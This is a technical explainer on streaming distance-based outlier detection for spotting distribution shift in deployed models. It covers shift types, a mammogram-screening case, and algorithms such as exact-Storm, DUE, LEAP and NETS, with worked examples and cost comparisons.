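# Streaming outlier detection for monitoring distribution shift in deployed models

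## Outliers, distribution shift and sliding windows

Streaming outlier detection means finding unusual points in data that keep arriving. When the data are inputs to a deployed machine-learning model, a rise in unusual inputs can indicate that the model is now receiving data unlike its training data. Distance-based methods flag an input when too few other inputs are close to it. Database researchers developed these methods for fixed tables in the late 1990s and later adapted them to streams, where the points used for comparison keep changing.

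Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google model that uses mammograms to identify women who should be recalled for further examination. On archived images, the model recalled 6.3% of cases from an older type of Hologic machine and 10.9% from a newer type. The team then ran it at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24, without affecting patient care, initially using thresholds chosen on data from about 2016. After roughly two weeks, the model was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The model had not changed, and the team attributes the problem to the eight-year gap, which brought new machines, a different mix of cases and more selective human readers. The model still ranked cancers above healthy breasts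 about as well as before, so raising the threshold corrected part of the problem.

A label is the correct answer for an input, here whether the woman has cancer. In the archived data, the team had up to 39 months of follow-up to establish it. During deployment they could not wait that long, so they monitored the recall rate as a stand-in. Such delays are common, and *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams* points out that in some applications the label may never arrive. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) caution that a change in a model's predictions does not by itself establish that the predictions have got worse. A change in its inputs does not establish this either.

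### Turning inputs into vectors

A monitor must represent each input as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, before it can measure distances. The crudest choice is the raw features, such as the age and blood pressure in a patient record or the brightness of every pixel in an image. Kelly and colleagues excluded mammograms smaller than 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, so the raw vector for a single view would hold at least six million numbers, and a slight change in the patient's position would alter many of them.

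A neural network can turn an input into a shorter vector. It processes the input in layers, and the values that a layer computes are its activation. The activation of a late layer often serves as an embedding, a vector in which inputs that the network treats alike tend to be close together. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compares monitoring tools on aerial photographs, using the values just before the classification layer. In ResNet-18, the smallest of its three networks, that gives 512 numbers per image. The usual distance between two such vectors *x* and *y* is the Euclidean distance, √Σ(*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

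### Odd points and changed streams

An outlier is a single observation so unlike the rest that one suspects a different mechanism produced it, a description that Knorr and Ng (1998) borrow from the statistician Hawkins in *Algorithms for Mining Distance-Based Outliers in Large Datasets*. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of data in deployment and that in training. It is a property of many points taken together, and it can occur with or without outliers, just as outliers can occur without it.

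Outliers and distribution shift can each occur without the other. For example, a classifier might name the animal in pictures from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that ecologists leave in the wild. If one picture in 10,000 shows only a raindrop on the lens, in both training and deployment, each raindrop picture is an outlier but there is no shift. Now suppose the training pictures were half deer and half foxes, and after a hard winter nine in ten show deer. The distribution has shifted substantially, but no single picture is an outlier because each resembles thousands from training.

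A new camera trap can produce outliers and a distribution shift at once. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), which uses the iWildCam collection of camera-trap pictures, lists illumination, camera angle and background among the things that differ from trap to trap. If the new camera's pictures lie far from all earlier ones, the first few are outliers, and the run of them is a shift. Whether later pictures still look like outliers depends on whether the monitor compares them with training data or with recent data, which soon includes neighbours from the same camera.

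Real shifts often fall in between. Almansour and Tonguz trained ResNet-18 on one collection of aerial scenes and tested it on another, using only the classes the two share. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. Six methods that score images one at a time distinguished the two collections only moderately well. A Cramér–von Mises test, which compares the distribution of a whole batch with that of a reference set, detected the change at a consistently high rate in batches of just 16 images. That rate covers only batches that had shifted, so it doesn't show how often the test raises false alarms. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if small differences that are hard to detect in one image become easier to detect across many.

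### Which shifts reach the inputs

Here *x* is an input, *y* is its label and *p* is a probability distribution. Covariate shift is a change in *p*(*x*), the distribution of inputs, while *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. A new camera causes it if the correct label for each picture stays the same. Label shift is a change in *p*(*y*), the share of each label, while *p*(*x*|*y*), the appearance of each class, stays the same, as when a hard winter changes the proportions of species. Concept shift is a change in *p*(*y*|*x*), so that the same input has a different correct label, as when zoologists split one species into two and half the old labels become wrong. Stream researchers often call a change in *p*(*x*) "virtual drift" and a change in *p*(*y*|*x*) "real drift", and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*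 (2026) stresses that the categories can overlap.

A monitor that receives only inputs can observe only *p*(*x*). Covariate shift changes *p*(*x*) by definition. Label shift changes it indirectly, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) includes in its problem statement. Since *p*(*x*) is the sum of *p*(*x*|*y*)*p*(*y*) over the classes, new class shares change the mix of inputs, provided the classes look different from one another. An outlier detector may still miss the change. In the deer-and-fox case, the evidence is in the proportions, so a search for isolated points could find nothing.

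Concept shift is harder to detect. If *p*(*y*|*x*) changes and *p*(*x*) does not, the inputs before and after are statistically identical, and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) concludes that detection without labels is impossible. The paper describes a partial exception, in which two clusters of points slowly trade places. Comparing the first day with the last shows nothing, but a monitor with a suitable window may be able to follow the movement in between. Concept shift that also changes the inputs can be detected without labels. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) concludes that label-free detectors can find only this mixed kind of shift and virtual drift. It adds that virtual drift can do harm even when the correct answers stay the same, since the model's error may change with the inputs it receives. For example,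 a new camera might send the classifier far more night-time pictures, on which it was always weak.

Research on drift in unlabelled streams came late. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) describes itself as the first survey of the subject, after many surveys of drift in labelled streams. Monitoring for concept drift is also rare in practice. Only two of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed cover it.

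Shifts also differ in speed. A camera that goes live overnight causes an abrupt change. If a park replaces its cameras one by one, old and new pictures coexist for a while and the change is gradual. A lens that slowly clouds over causes an incremental change, with no clear point where the change happens. "Drift" is the usual word for shift over the course of a stream, although *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (2022) notes that many writers keep "shift" for abrupt changes and "drift" for smoother ones.

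### The distance-based test

Two points are neighbours if the distance between them is at most a radius R. A distance-based outlier is a point with fewer than K neighbours, not counting itself, and any other point is an inlier. *Real-Time Distance-Based Outlier Detection in Data Streams* (Tran, Mun and Shahabi, 2021) uses this definition for streams.

In Knorr and Ng's original wording, a point is an outlier if at least a given fraction of the data set lies farther from it than a given distance. If the data set has 100,000 points and the fraction is 99.95%, at most 50 points may lie within that distance. This count includes the point itself, so an outlier has fewer than 50 neighbours, and K is 50.

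The test is appealing largely because it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. It can also reproduce a textbook rule for bell-shaped data. Knorr and Ng report that a fraction of 0.9988 and a distance of 0.13 standard deviations pick out the points that lie three or more standard deviations from the mean. The test also catches unusual combinations of ordinary values. In ice-hockey statistics from 1996, Knorr and Ng's program flagged the player Alexander Mogilny, whose figures for games played and four kinds of goal were rare in combination, though none was extreme on its own.

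Choosing R is awkward, and Knorr and Ng left it to a human expert and some trial and error. Two years later, in *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets*, Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim objected both to this and to the lack of ranking in a yes-or-no test, which treats a point with no neighbours the same as one that falls a single neighbour short. They proposed scoring each point by the distance to its K-th nearest neighbour instead. The larger this K-th neighbour distance, the emptier the point's surroundings.

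Flagging points whose K-th neighbour distance is above R selects the same outliers as the original test, which flags points with fewer than K neighbours within R. Let *d*₁ ≤ *d*₂ ≤ *d*₃ ≤ … be the sorted distances from a point to all the others. If *d*_K is at most R, the K nearest points all lie within R, so the point is an inlier under both tests. If *d*_K is greater than R, at most K − 1 points lie within R, so the point is an outlier under both. For example, suppose K is 3 and the sorted distances are 0.4, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.0. With R = 1, the point has two neighbours and its third distance, 1.3, exceeds R, so it is an outlier. With R = 1.5, it has three neighbours and is an inlier.

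A program that counts neighbours can stop as soon as it reaches K. Computing the score takes more work but lets an engineer pick the threshold afterwards. Ramaswamy and colleagues used no threshold and instead reported the *n* points with the largest scores. This suits a search through a fixed table but not the monitoring of a stream, because it flags *n* points whether or not the data has shifted.

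Researchers judge detectors mainly by three measures. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary points that the detector flags at a given threshold. The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true outlier gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary point. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision over all levels of recall, where precision is the share of flagged points that are true outliers and recall is the share of true outliers that the detector flags.

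The six single-image methods that Almansour and Tonguz tried on ResNet-18 reached AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. At a threshold with a 95% true-positive rate, their false-positive rates were between 83% and 88%, which is close to flagging everything. Even an excellent AUROC can mislead when outliers are rare. If 100 of a million inputs are outliers, a detector that catches all 100 at a 1% false-positive rate has an AUROC of at least 0.99, but it also raises about 10,000 false flags, so only about one flag in a hundred is correct. A precision-recall curve shows this low precision.

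### Windows and the cost of starting over

A stream has no fixed end, so a monitor cannot keep every point for comparison and instead keeps a window. A count-based window holds the W most recent points. Each time it moves, S new points, together called a slide, enter at once and the S oldest leave. Tran and colleagues give an example with W = 8, S = 4 and K = 4. The first window holds points 1 to 8, and the next holds points 5 to 12. Point 7 starts as an inlier, with points 2, 3, 4 and 5 as its neighbours. When the window moves, it loses three of those neighbours and gains only point 9, so it becomes an outlier although its values have not changed.

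A time-based window holds the inputs from a fixed period, such as the last hour, so its size varies with traffic. With a fixed K, an ordinary input may lack K neighbours at quiet times simply because few inputs have arrived. Tran and colleagues, like the earlier work they build on, use count-based windows, which avoid this problem and also keep the number of points to process constant.

The windows for their larger data sets contain 100,000 points. The direct approach is a nested loop, like the one Knorr and Ng describe, that compares points pair by pair. A full pass over W points computes W(W − 1)/2 distances, or about five billion for this window. With embeddings of 512 numbers, each distance takes some 1,500 arithmetic operations, so a single window requires between seven and eight trillion. Storing all the distances would take about 20 gigabytes at four bytes each. Knorr and Ng's loop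 avoids some comparisons by dropping a point once it has enough neighbours, but an outlier never has enough, so the loop compares it with every other point in the window.

Most of this work is repetition. When 1,000 new points replace the 1,000 oldest, 99,000 points remain, and the distances among them don't change. Only about 99.5 million pairs, 2% of the total, include a new point. A monitor that starts over at every slide also recomputes the distances for the other 98%, which incremental updating avoids.

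## Updating neighbour counts as the window slides

Distances among the points that stay in the window don't change, so a monitor only has to update their neighbour counts. An arriving point can turn an outlier into an inlier by giving it the neighbour it lacked, and a departing point can do the reverse. Kontaki, Gounaris and colleagues (2011), in *Continuous Monitoring of Distance-Based Outliers over Data Streams*, base their method on the fact that arrivals are unpredictable but each stored point's departure time follows from its arrival time. A program can therefore schedule in advance the checks that departures make necessary.

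### Preceding and succeeding neighbours

*Distance-based Outlier Detection in Data Streams* (Tran, Fan and Shahabi, 2016) defines a preceding neighbour of a point as one that leaves the window before the point does, and a succeeding neighbour as one that leaves in the same slide as the point or later. Any two neighbours that arrive in the same slide are therefore succeeding neighbours of each other.

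A stream of single numbers is enough to show how the counts change. Let R = 1, K = 2, W = 8 and S = 4, and let three slides arrive:

- slide 1: 1.0, 5.0, 1.4, 5.4
- slide 2: 5.8, 1.2, 1.6, 1.9
- slide 3: 8.0, 8.3, 8.6, 1.5

After slide 1 alone, every point has a single neighbour and would be an outlier. Slide 2 changes that. The point 5.8 lies within 1 of both 5.0 and 5.4, and the other three new points lie within 1 of both 1.0 and 1.4. All eight points in the first full window are inliers. Then slide 3 enters and slide 1 leaves, with these results for the points now in the window:

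| Point | Neighbours in the first window (preceding + succeeding) | Neighbours in the second window (preceding + succeeding) | Status in the second window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 | 2 + 0 | 0 + 0 | outlier |
| 1.2 | 2 + 2 | 0 + 3 | safe inlier |
| 1.6 | 2 + 2 | 0 + 3 | safe inlier |
| 1.9 | 2 + 2 | 0 + 3 | safe inlier |
| 8.0 | not yet arrived | 0 + 2 | safe inlier |
| 8.3 | not yet arrived | 0 + 2 | safe inlier |
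| 8.6 | not yet arrived | 0 + 2 | safe inlier |
| 1.5 | not yet arrived | 3 + 0 | unsafe inlier |

The point 5.8 loses its only two neighbours when slide 1 expires, gains none and becomes an outlier. The point 1.2 also loses two neighbours, 1.0 and 1.4, but it keeps 1.6 and 1.9 and gains 1.5, so it remains an inlier. Nothing near 8 had appeared before slide 3, yet 8.0, 8.3 and 8.6 are inliers on arrival because each has the other two as neighbours. This test can therefore miss a shift that arrives as a group.

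An inlier with at least K succeeding neighbours is safe, meaning that it can never become an outlier. Its succeeding neighbours stay within distance R of it and never leave the window before it does, so every later window that contains the inlier also contains at least K of its neighbours.

An inlier with fewer than K succeeding neighbours is unsafe. In its last window, it is in the oldest slide and all its preceding neighbours have left the window, so it will be an outlier unless enough new neighbours have arrived. The point 1.5 is unsafe because all three of its neighbours are in slide 2. When that slide leaves the window, 1.5 will need two neighbours from slide 4 to remain an inlier.

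Most points in a typical window are safe. Angiulli and Fassetti (2010), in *Distance-based outlier queries in data streams*, calculate that 97% are safe in a normally distributed stream with W = 10,000, K = 12 and R = 0.13 standard deviations. A safe inlier needs no more checks, but an exact detector must still store it, because it may count as a neighbour of later points. For example, the point 1.5 is an inlier only because 1.2, 1.6 and 1.9 are still in the window.

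### Lists of neighbours and counts for future windows

The most direct incremental method stores a link between every pair of neighbours and deletes a point's links when it leaves the window. *Mining neighbor-based patterns in data streams* (Yang, Rundensteiner and Ward, 2013) uses this method as a baseline. The method runs one range query, a search for all stored points within R, for each new point, so each slide takes S searches, compared with W for starting over. However, the number of links can grow with the square of W, and on real data the baseline used on average 15 times as much memory as starting over.

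Angiulli and Fassetti's exact-Storm stores far less. For each point, it keeps a count of succeeding neighbours and a list of up to K of the most recent preceding ones. A count is enough for the succeeding neighbours because none of them leaves the window before the point does. Older preceding neighbours can be left off the list because, while any of them is still in the window, the K more recent ones are too, and they are enough to make the point an inlier.

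At each slide, exact-Storm does the following:

1. It removes the departing points from the index that serves the range queries, often an M-tree.
2. It runs a range query for each new point. Neighbours from older slides go on the new point's list, and the succeeding count of each of them rises by one. When two new points are neighbours, each adds one to the other's count.
3. It goes through all points in the window and adds each point's succeeding count to the number of entries on its list that have not expired. If the sum is below K, the point is an outlier.

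After slide 2, the record for 5.8 consists of the list (5.0, 5.4) and a count of 0. The record for 1.2 has the list (1.0, 1.4) and a count of 2. When slide 1 leaves, both entries for 5.8 expire and its total falls to 0, while the count for 1.2 rises to 3 with the arrival of 1.5. The new point 1.5 has three preceding neighbours, but its list holds only 1.6 and 1.9, which is enough to reach K. (The original version moves the window one point at a time, so it separates preceding from succeeding neighbours by order of arrival alone. It also starts each count at 1, because there a point counts as its own neighbour.)

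Expired entries stay on the lists to avoid the overhead of deleting them, as Toliopoulos, Gounaris and colleagues (2019) explain in *Continuous Outlier Mining of Streaming Data in Flink*. The entries are in order of arrival, so a binary search finds the oldest valid one in about log K steps. The final pass over the window therefore takes time proportional to W log K, and the lists take memory proportional to KW. Tran and colleagues criticise exact-Storm for keeping lists even for safe inliers. However, the original algorithm deletes a point's list once the point becomes safe, so their measurements may overstate its memory use.

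Abstract-C removes the search through the lists. Yang, Rundensteiner and Ward introduced it in *Neighbor-Based Pattern Detection for Windows Over Streaming Data* (2009). It relies on every point's departure time being predictable. If S divides W, each point appears in exactly W/S windows. For each point, Abstract-C stores one neighbour count for each of these windows, based on the points that have arrived so far.

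In the example, W/S is 2. On arrival, 5.8 gets the counts (2, 0), because both its neighbours will be gone by the second window. The point 1.2 gets (4, 2). When slide 1 leaves, Abstract-C deletes the first number from each record, leaving 0 for 5.8 and 2 for 1.2. The arrival of 1.5 then raises the count for 1.2 to 3. The record for 1.5 is (3, 0), so the counts already include the loss of all three of its neighbours at the next slide.

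Abstract-C reads only one number per point to report outliers, but one new neighbour can change many counts, and both time and memory grow with W²/S. With W = 100,000 and S = 1,000, a new point needs 100 counts. Older points need fewer because they have fewer windows left, so the whole window needs about five million. With S = 1, the total rises to about five billion. Memory for exact-Storm's lists does not grow in this way as the slides get smaller.

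### Checking only the points that lose neighbours

Both exact-Storm and Abstract-C examine every point in the window at every slide, although most points cannot have changed status. DUE (Direct Update of Events), by Kontaki and colleagues, avoids this. It leaves out safe inliers, keeping only the current outliers in a list and the unsafe inliers in a priority queue, ordered by when each will next lose a neighbour it needs.

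For an unsafe inlier with *s* succeeding neighbours, DUE stores only the K − *s* most recent preceding neighbours. Together these total exactly K, so the point becomes an outlier when the first stored neighbour leaves the window. The time of that departure determines the point's place in the queue.

After slide 2 of the example, the queue contains only 5.8, which will be checked when slide 1 leaves the window. When that happens, DUE moves 5.8 to the outlier list without processing the other three points still in the window. It then runs range queries for the four new points. The three near 8 are immediately safe, and 1.5 joins the queue to be checked when slide 2 leaves.

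A new arrival can postpone a point's check. Suppose K is 2 and a point has two preceding neighbours, one leaving at the next slide and the other a slide later. If a new neighbour arrives now, it and the later-leaving neighbour are enough to keep the point an inlier, so DUE drops the earlier one and postpones the check by one slide. A lazy variant, LUE, leaves the queue unchanged, checks the point at the next slide, and reinserts it with a later time because it is still an inlier. Postponing a check takes less time than removing one from the front of the queue, which takes time proportional to log W. But in dense data each arrival has many neighbours and the postponements add up, so Kontaki and colleagues recommend LUE for dense data and DUE for sparser data.

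Maintaining DUE's queue takes time proportional to at most W log W per slide. DUE's memory use, like exact-Storm's, is proportional to at most KW. DUE still runs a full range query for every new point.

### Searching the newest slides first

A search of the window can stop once it has found K neighbours, as in Knorr and Ng's nested loop. Cao, Yang and colleagues call this rule minimal probing and build their LEAP algorithm on it in *Scalable Distance-Based Outlier Detection over High-Volume Data Streams* (2014). Suppose K is 50 and 1% of the points in a window of 100,000 are neighbours of a given point. Without an index, a full range query compares that point with all the others, while a search that stops at K neighbours needs about 5,000 comparisons on average.

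Recent neighbours stay in the window longer than old ones, so LEAP starts its search in the slide in which the point arrived and works backwards through older slides. Each slide can have its own small index. For every point, LEAP records how many neighbours it found in each slide. Each slide also has a trigger list of the points to re-examine when that slide leaves the window. In Cao and colleagues' version, a point goes on the list of the slide where its search stopped.

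In the example, LEAP finds no neighbours of 5.8 in slide 2, so it searches slide 1, finds 5.0 and 5.4, and adds 5.8 to slide 1's trigger list. For 1.2, it finds 1.6 and 1.9 in slide 2 and stops searching. These two neighbours make 1.2 safe, so LEAP never has to find its other neighbours, 1.0 and 1.4.

When slide 1 leaves, LEAP deletes the two neighbours recorded for 5.8 and looks for replacements in slide 3, the only slide it has not yet searched for this point. It finds none, so 5.8 is an outlier. LEAP must then search each new slide for neighbours of 5.8 until the point has K neighbours or leaves the window. LEAP puts 1.5 on slide 2's trigger list. If slide 4 contained 1.3 and 1.7, LEAP would find them when slide 2 left, and 1.5 would become safe.

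Cao and colleagues prove that LEAP uses the least computing time of any search strategy over a point's whole stay in the window. The proof assumes that every strategy needs the same effort, on average, to find one neighbour. It also considers each point separately, so it doesn't rule out a faster method that handles nearby points together. MCOD, which groups neighbouring points into micro-clusters, was faster than LEAP in most settings in Tran and colleagues' comparison.

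### Storing only a sample of the safe inliers

The four methods described so far give exact answers but store the whole window. Approx-Storm, also by Angiulli and Fassetti, saves memory in two ways. It keeps all outliers and unsafe inliers but only a random sample of the safe inliers, limited to a chosen fraction ρ of the window size. It also replaces each point's list of preceding neighbours with one number *f*, the fraction of the stored safe inliers within R of the point when it arrives.

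Approx-Storm estimates a point's total neighbour count as *fm* + *s*, where *m* is the number of older points in the current window and *s* is the exact count of the point's succeeding neighbours. As the point ages, *m* shrinks and *s* makes up more of the total, so the estimate becomes more reliable.

Angiulli and Fassetti show that a sample of *z*²/(4ε²) points is enough to keep the error in *f* to at most ε, where *z* is 1.645 for 90% confidence. With ε = 0.025, this is about 1,080 points regardless of window size, which is 11% of a 10,000-point window and 1.1% of a 100,000-point window.

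In a window of 10,000, an error of 0.025 amounts to 250 neighbours. This is the worst case, which occurs when half the points in the window are neighbours of the point being tested. For a point with 100 neighbours, the same sample gives an error of about 50. When K is 100, Approx-Storm can therefore easily misjudge a point near the threshold, but it will rarely misjudge one with 300 neighbours.

Angiulli and Fassetti tested approx-Storm with W = 10,000 and K = 30, treating exact-Storm's output as the truth. With ρ = 0.05, it stored about 7% of the window and processed each point roughly 20 times faster than exact-Storm. On ocean-sensor data, 90% of the points it flagged were true outliers, and it found 86% of all true outliers. On network-connection records, the figures were 98% and 93%.

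The estimate *fm* assumes that a point's preceding neighbours are spread evenly over the window, which may not hold under drift. Suppose a point arrives with 100 neighbours, all in the older half of the window, because the stream has since moved elsewhere. Once half the window has been replaced, all 100 have left, but approx-Storm still estimates 50. With K = 30, it would report the point as an inlier even though it has no neighbours.

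No method can guarantee a saving of this size on every stream. Kontaki, Gounaris and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient and Flexible Algorithms for Monitoring Distance-Based Outliers over Data Streams*, prove that any method that reads the stream once needs memory proportional to W in the worst case, even if it only estimates the number of outliers and may sometimes fail. Their proof starts with points so far apart that none is a neighbour of another. Two people each hold a private string of zeros and ones, and each places a neighbour beside the *i*-th point if the *i*-th digit of their string is 0. A point stays isolated only if both strings have a 1 in its position. Distinguishing zero outliers from one therefore reveals whether the strings share a 1, and earlier work had shown that this requires one person to send the other a message about as long as the string. The detector's memory can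 serve as that message, so it must be at least as large. Approx-Storm is consistent with this result because it saves memory only when most points are safe inliers.

### Costs and measured speeds

Tran and colleagues give these worst-case costs per slide, where O(W), for example, means growth at most in proportion to W:

| Method | Record for each point | Time | Memory | Work or storage saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
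| exact-Storm | succeeding count, up to K preceding neighbours | O(W log K) | O(KW) | distances between points that stay |
| Abstract-C | one count per remaining window | O(W²/S) | O(W²/S + W) | searching lists for expired neighbours |
| DUE | as exact-Storm, with a queue of unsafe inliers | O(W log W) | O(KW) | checks on points that cannot have become outliers |
| LEAP | neighbours found in each slide | O(W² log S / S) | O(W²/S) | searching on after K neighbours |
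| approx-Storm | succeeding count, one fraction | O(W) | O(W) | storing most safe inliers |

The time bounds are a poor guide to actual speed. The bounds for exact-Storm and DUE mainly reflect the work of maintaining the records. If the index can't rule out any points, the range queries for one slide compute about SW distances, which is far more than W log K or W log W when slides are large. LEAP's bound looks bad because it covers the case where every point has to search every slide.

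Tran and colleagues implemented all the methods in Java and ran them on the same machine, by default with K = 50 and about 1% outliers. Exact-Storm, Abstract-C and DUE took similar amounts of time, even though DUE skips the pass over the window. This suggests the range queries, which all three run in full, take most of the time. LEAP was consistently faster than these three across window sizes. DUE always needed less memory than exact-Storm, and Abstract-C's memory use grew fastest with window size.

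LEAP's advantage depends on the stream. In ocean-sensor and stock data, consecutive values tend to be similar, so LEAP found K neighbours for most points within a few recent slides. In a synthetic stream of independent draws from three bell curves, it had to search further back, and it was the slowest method when K was 70 or more. Very small slides also slow LEAP down because it has to search more of them. It ran fastest when a slide was 10% to 20% of the window.

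LEAP is faster when outliers are rare, since only an outlier forces it to search the whole window. Cao and colleagues compared it with DUE on synthetic data with a window of 100,000 points and fewer than one outlier in 10,000. Stopping at K neighbours made the search about 10 times faster than DUE, and starting with the newest slides made it about 100 times faster again. Neither comparison used vectors of more than 55 numbers, so they do not show how the methods would perform on embeddings with hundreds of numbers.

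Yoon, Lee and Lee (2019) point out in *NETS* that all these methods also waste work by processing departures and arrivals separately. If slide 3 had contained 5.1 and 5.5, the point 5.8 would have lost two neighbours and gained two, but DUE would still have moved it to the outlier list and back within one slide. In practice, new points often land close to where old ones have just left, because data tend to cluster. When Yoon and colleagues divided the space of six real data sets into equal cells, the fullest quarter of the cells held between 42% and 97% of the points. A method that first subtracts departures from arrivals in each cell can skip the changes that cancel out.

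## Grouping points into grid cells

A grid divides the space of possible vectors into cells of equal size. A monitor that stores a count for each cell can often classify all the points in a cell at once, without measuring any distances. Knorr and Ng used cells this way for fixed tables, and Yoon and colleagues adapted the idea to sliding windows in their algorithm NETS.

In two dimensions, Knorr and Ng's cells are squares with a diagonal of R/2. Points in touching cells are therefore at most R apart, so a point's neighbours include every other point in the surrounding 3 × 3 block. If that block holds more than K points, every point in the central cell is an inlier. All of a point's neighbours lie within the surrounding 7 × 7 block, because any point outside it is at least three cell widths, or about 1.06R, away. If this larger block holds K points or fewer, every point in the central cell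 is an outlier. The program computes distances only for cells that meet neither condition.

### Two bounds on the number of neighbours

NETS uses larger cells, with a diagonal of R. A cube with side *a* in *d* dimensions has a diagonal of *a*√*d*, so each cell has a side length of R/√*d*. To place a point, the program divides each coordinate by this side length and rounds the result down.

No two points in the same cell are more than R apart, so each point in a cell of *n* points has at least *n* − 1 neighbours.

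The points in nearby cells give an upper bound on a point's number of neighbours. Each point is at most half a diagonal, R/2, from the centre of its cell, and neighbours are at most R apart. By the triangle inequality, if two points in different cells are neighbours, the centres of their cells are at most R/2 + R + R/2 = 2R apart. If the other cells with centres within 2R of the original cell's centre hold *m* points in total, each point in the original cell has at most *n* − 1 + *m* neighbours.

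A cell is an inlier cell if the lower bound is at least K, and an outlier cell if the upper bound is below K. Any other cell is undecided. With K = 5 in two dimensions, three cells might look like this:

| Points in the cell | Points in nearby cells | Lower bound | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | any number | 5 | 5 or more | all six are inliers |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | both are outliers |
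| 2 | 7 | 1 | 8 | undecided |

Each of the two points in the undecided cell has one certain neighbour and needs four of the seven nearby points to be within R. One point can be an inlier and the other an outlier. If four of the seven lie to the right of the cell and three to the left, the right-hand point may be within R of all four, while the left-hand point is within R of only three.

### Cancelling arrivals against departures

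When the window slides, NETS subtracts the number of expired points in each cell from the number of new points in that cell. It adds this net effect to the cell's stored count and then applies the two bounds. The update takes time proportional to S plus the number of occupied cells.

The stream of single numbers used earlier, with R = 1 and K = 2, shows the effect. In one dimension the side of a cell equals R, so the occupied cells run from 1 to 2, from 5 to 6 and, later, from 8 to 9. When slide 3 (8.0, 8.3, 8.6, 1.5) replaces slide 1 (1.0, 5.0, 1.4, 5.4), the counts change as follows:

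| Cell | Old count | New points | Expired points | Net effect | New count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 4 | inlier cell |
| 5 to 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 1 | outlier cell |
| 8 to 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | +3 | 3 | inlier cell |

NETS reaches the same results as the point-by-point methods without computing any distances. The only point left between 5 and 6 is 5.8, and the cells close enough to contain a neighbour are empty. If slide 3 had contained 5.1 and 5.5, the net effect in that cell would have been zero, and 5.8 would have remained an inlier.

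When the stream drifts, fewer changes cancel, because new points land away from where old ones leave. The results stay exact, since neither bound depends on cancellation. As before, the test misses the new group near 8, because its three points form an inlier cell when they arrive.

### Searching the undecided cells

For a point in an undecided cell, NETS already has a count of the neighbours inside the cell. It searches nearby cells for more, one slide at a time, and stops when the total reaches K. Like LEAP, it records how many outside neighbours it found in each slide, so it can often skip the search in the next window.

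Yoon and colleagues give an example with K = 5. A point has two neighbours in its own cell, and the search finds one outside neighbour in the oldest slide and two in the next. That makes five, so the search stops. When the window moves, the point loses the outside neighbour in the oldest slide, but its own cell gains another point. The total is still five, so the point remains an inlier without a new search. The stored count may be too low because NETS has not searched every slide, which can cause an unnecessary search but never a wrong answer.

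### Speed and memory

Yoon and colleagues tested NETS on one synthetic and six real data sets with between 1 and 55 dimensions. They used K = 50 and chose R so that about 1% of points were outliers. Each window held 100,000 points and each slide 5,000, except for the ocean and forest data, which used windows of 10,000 and slides of 500.

| Data | Dimensions | Points in inlier cells | Points in outlier cells | Points in undecided cells | Share of time spent searching for single points' neighbours |
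|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic bell curves | 1 | 98.7% | 0.80% | 0.50% | 43% |
| Stock trades | 1 | 99.5% | 0.37% | 0.13% | 34% |
| Ocean sensors | 3 | 98.7% | 0.40% | 0.90% | 47% |
| Electricity use | 7 | 98.4% | 0.20% | 1.40% | 11% |
| Household gas sensors | 10 | 98.7% | 0.80% | 0.50% | 6% |
| Chemical sensors | 16 | 94.1% | 0.30% | 5.60% | 81% |
| Forest cover | 55 | 89.2% | 0.40% | 10.40% | 78% |

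NETS was on average 10 times faster than the micro-cluster method MCOD and 24 times faster than LEAP across the six real data sets. The gap was widest on the synthetic data, where NETS took 0.01 seconds per window and the other two each took more than a second. On the ocean data, NETS took 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 40 for the others.

Large slides favour NETS because more arrivals and departures can cancel out. When Yoon and colleagues raised the slide size from 5% to 100% of the window on the household gas data, the time per window rose from 0.11 to 0.64 seconds for NETS, from 0.76 to 6.7 seconds for MCOD and from 0.64 to 154 seconds for LEAP.

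The advantage of NETS depends heavily on R. When Yoon and colleagues cut R to a tenth of its default value, cells became so small that few points shared one, and NETS lost much of its lead on most of the data sets they report. A larger K also slows NETS, because fewer cells then hold enough points to count as inlier cells.

The evidence on NETS's memory use is mixed. Yoon and colleagues found that it needed about as much memory as MCOD and LEAP, except on the forest data. Tran and colleagues later ran the published code on the same data sets and measured a much larger difference in high dimensions. NETS's peak memory was about 10 times MCOD's on the chemical data and 13 times on the forest data, which they attribute to the grid.

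### Why grids fail in many dimensions

The number of nearby cells grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. The centres of two cells differ by a whole number of cell sides along each axis. If these numbers are *k*₁, …, *k*_d, the distance between the centres is (R/√*d*)·√(*k*₁² + … + *k*_d²). It is at most 2R when *k*₁² + … + *k*_d² ≤ 4*d*. Leaving out the cell itself, this condition gives:

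| Dimensions | Nearby cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 |
| 3 | 178 |
| 4 | 1,280 |
| 5 | 9,904 |

In ten dimensions, a cell has more than 200 million neighbouring cells. Some of these are too far away to contain a neighbour of any point in the cell. In three dimensions, for example, 54 of the 178 neighbouring cells are three steps away along one axis, which leaves a gap of two cell sides, or 1.15R. NETS still counts their points towards the upper bound, so it finds fewer outlier cells than it could.

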